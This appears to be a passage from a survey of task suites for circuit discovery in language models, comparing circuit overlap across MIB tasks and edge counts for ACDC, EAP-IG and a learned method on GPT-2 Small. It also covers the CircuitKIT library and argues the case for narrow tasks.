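MIB's multiple-choice tasks are the most likely to duplicate each other. Li and Subramani report that the component circuits for ARC Easy and ARC Challenge overlap by 0.76 to 0.96, depending on the model. They are also the only two tasks whose neuron circuits overlap much (0.35 to 0.56), so for circuit discovery they are close to being one task.

The colour questions are somewhat more distinct. With RelP, their component circuits overlap with the ARC circuits by 0.46 to 0.86, but their neuron circuits overlap by at most 0.19. The average component overlap over all pairs of tasks is about 0.38. The models therefore use many of the same heads and MLP blocks to answer both kinds of question, but mostly different neurons inside the blocks.

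The counterfactuals probably increase this overlap. For both kinds of question, Li and Subramani used the MIB counterfactuals that reorder the options, and these favour components that select a label. Only one of the five models, Gemma-2, is also in MIB, so the overlap could differ in MIB's larger models.

A discovery method can perform differently on two tasks even when their circuits are similar. In Mueller and colleagues' results, EAP-IG-activations did well on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 and badly on both ARC tasks. The colour questions and ARC therefore test that method differently, while ARC Easy and ARC Challenge give almost the same result. ARC prompts are longer and more varied, which might explain the difference even if the mechanism is the same.

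MIB's 11 model-task pairs also fall into three groups, based on what the model has to do: choose a name, calculate a number or output an answer label. The table shows each group's average CMD score (lower is better) on the public test prompts.

| Group | Pairs | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name (IOI) | 4 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Number (arithmetic) | 1 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
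| Label (colour questions and ARC) | 6 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.160 |
| Average of the three groups | | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.060 |

EAP-IG-inputs stays first when each group counts equally. But the three methods rank in opposite orders on IOI and the label tasks, though the gaps are small and EAP's poor result on IOI comes mostly from Qwen-2.5. Another label task would therefore mainly increase the weight of a group in which plain EAP already does well. A second task that requires calculation would be more useful, since the arithmetic group depends on one model.

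### Ten behaviours in GPT-2 Small

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used a wider range of tasks to train a discovery method. The method uses reinforcement learning to learn which edges to remove from GPT-2 Small while keeping the output close to the full model's. Khadka trained it on twelve behaviours and tested it on seven others.

The twelve training behaviours are four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. Khadka describes the versions within each family as one mechanism with different surface forms, so by this account the training set covers three mechanisms. The seven test behaviours add variety, including gendered pronouns, acronyms, capitals and simple logical deductions.

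Khadka also ran ACDC and EAP-IG on ten behaviours, one from each training family plus the seven test behaviours. The table gives the number of edges in each method's circuit if the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.9, measured by KL divergence. EAP-IG has two columns because Khadka scored its edges once by logit difference and once by KL divergence.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, logit difference | EAP-IG, KL divergence | Learned method |
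|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,123 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | not reached | not reached |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple deduction | 108 | not reached | not reached | 290 |
| Deduction with opposites | 155 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 700 |
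| Capitals | not reached | not reached | 3,000 | not reached |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC and EAP-IG need about the same number of edges on acronyms, but EAP-IG needs 13 to 19 times as many as ACDC on deduction with opposites, and it falls short on simple deduction even with 3,000 edges. If the suite had contained only Greater-Than, pronouns and acronyms, the two methods would have looked equally good, except that ACDC requires much more computation. On capitals, EAP-IG reached 0.9 only when KL divergence was used to score edges, while the learned method reached 0.89 and ACDC only 0.72. Khadka tried just three ACDC thresholds, so a lower one might have done better on capitals.

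These results are a good argument for more varied tasks, but the experiment covers only one small model, with twenty prompt pairs per behaviour. Khadka also left out induction, the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A faithful circuit for it required a starting set of about 16,000 edges, and the learned method could handle only 3,000. Leaving out tasks with widely spread mechanisms favours methods that look for small circuits.

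Khadka also checks the circuits for "specificity", but uses the word differently from Li and Subramani. Khadka compares each circuit with a random one of the same size. A circuit made of general-purpose components could easily pass this check, because random edges rarely form a working path. The check therefore can't show how many distinct mechanisms the ten behaviours involve.

### Turning ordinary datasets into tasks

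CircuitKIT, a software library by Seth and colleagues, has sixteen built-in tasks. They include the usual ones, such as IOI and Greater-Than, as well as film-review sentiment, yes-or-no reading questions and school mathematics problems. Some are closely related, such as IOI and a two-sentence version of it. One task, which tests whether a model follows instructions, is available only for evaluating models because it has no natural counterfactual.

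Users can also turn their own data into a task. They write a template for the original prompt and another for the counterfactual, and the library fills both from the columns of a table. If the data has no counterfactuals, the library can create them, for example by replacing one person's name with another's, or switch to discovery methods that don't need them.

The library then checks the data, including whether the two prompts have the same number of tokens, whether the answer is a single token and whether the model usually gets it right. These checks prevent meaningless comparisons between misaligned words, but they also limit which data can be used. In a trial on 334 requests, some harmful and some harmless, the library dropped 69 because the paired prompts had different lengths.

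In that trial, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to answer "No" to harmful requests and "Yes" to harmless ones. The circuit for refusing harmful requests preserved 85% of the difference between the two cases when the signals outside it came from the counterfactual prompts. When those signals were set to zero instead (zero ablation), the circuit favoured "Yes" on harmful requests more strongly than the full model did on harmless ones. It also contained 70% of the model's components, so finding it did little to narrow down where the behaviour arises.

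CircuitKIT makes wider comparisons possible, but Seth and colleagues have not published a ranking of discovery methods across all its tasks. They compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. On the yes-or-no reading questions, they measured how well Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still worked after they removed the 30% of components that each method ranked lowest. IBCircuit, a mask-learning method, preserved 98.6% of the accuracy, compared with 57.1% for EAP-IG and 51.9% for random removal. Across ten ways of ranking components, higher faithfulness went with lower accuracy after removal (a correlation of −0.78). This result comes from one run on one model and one task, but it suggests that a suite could cover more by testing practical uses of circuits as well as by adding prompts.

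### The case for narrow tasks

Most of these additions keep the same format: a short prompt, a paired counterfactual and a one-token answer. Li and Subramani note that their six tasks include no open-ended writing or multi-step problems. They do allow longer answers by summing the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Unlike MIB, they also run addition on Gemma and Qwen models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) keeps the one-token limit and runs subtraction only on Llama-3.1, but for Docstring it compares the right answer with 13 wrong ones instead of one.

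One good reason to keep tasks narrow is that it makes results comparable. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduced the mask-learning method in the pruning test, uses IOI and Greater-Than because earlier researchers had studied them. A new task would have no published scores or reference circuits to compare with. If every team chose its own tasks, nobody could tell whether a better score came from the method or from an easier task.

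Narrow tasks also give researchers more control. They replace only one name in an IOI prompt, so if patching a head changes the answer, the effect must come from that name. Changing the answer to a natural question often requires changing several words, any of which could cause the effect.

Findings from a narrow task can also be useful for other tasks and models. Merullo and colleagues used a circuit for one artificial task in GPT-2 Small to predict how to correct errors on a different task in a larger model. They present this as a reply to the criticism that research on toy tasks can't lead to a broader understanding.

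The main risk of covering few mechanisms is overfitting. If researchers keep tuning methods on IOI, the methods may become good at finding copying heads and little else. A suite can cover more mechanisms and still use short prompts, one-token answers and clean counterfactuals, for example by adding entity binding and simple deduction tasks. Entity binding requires edges that the addition circuit lacks, and the deduction tasks reveal a difference between ACDC and EAP-IG that doesn't show up on Greater-Than. Before adding a task, the makers of a suite could test the circuits for their existing tasks on it. If one of those circuits already worked well, the new task would probably add little.
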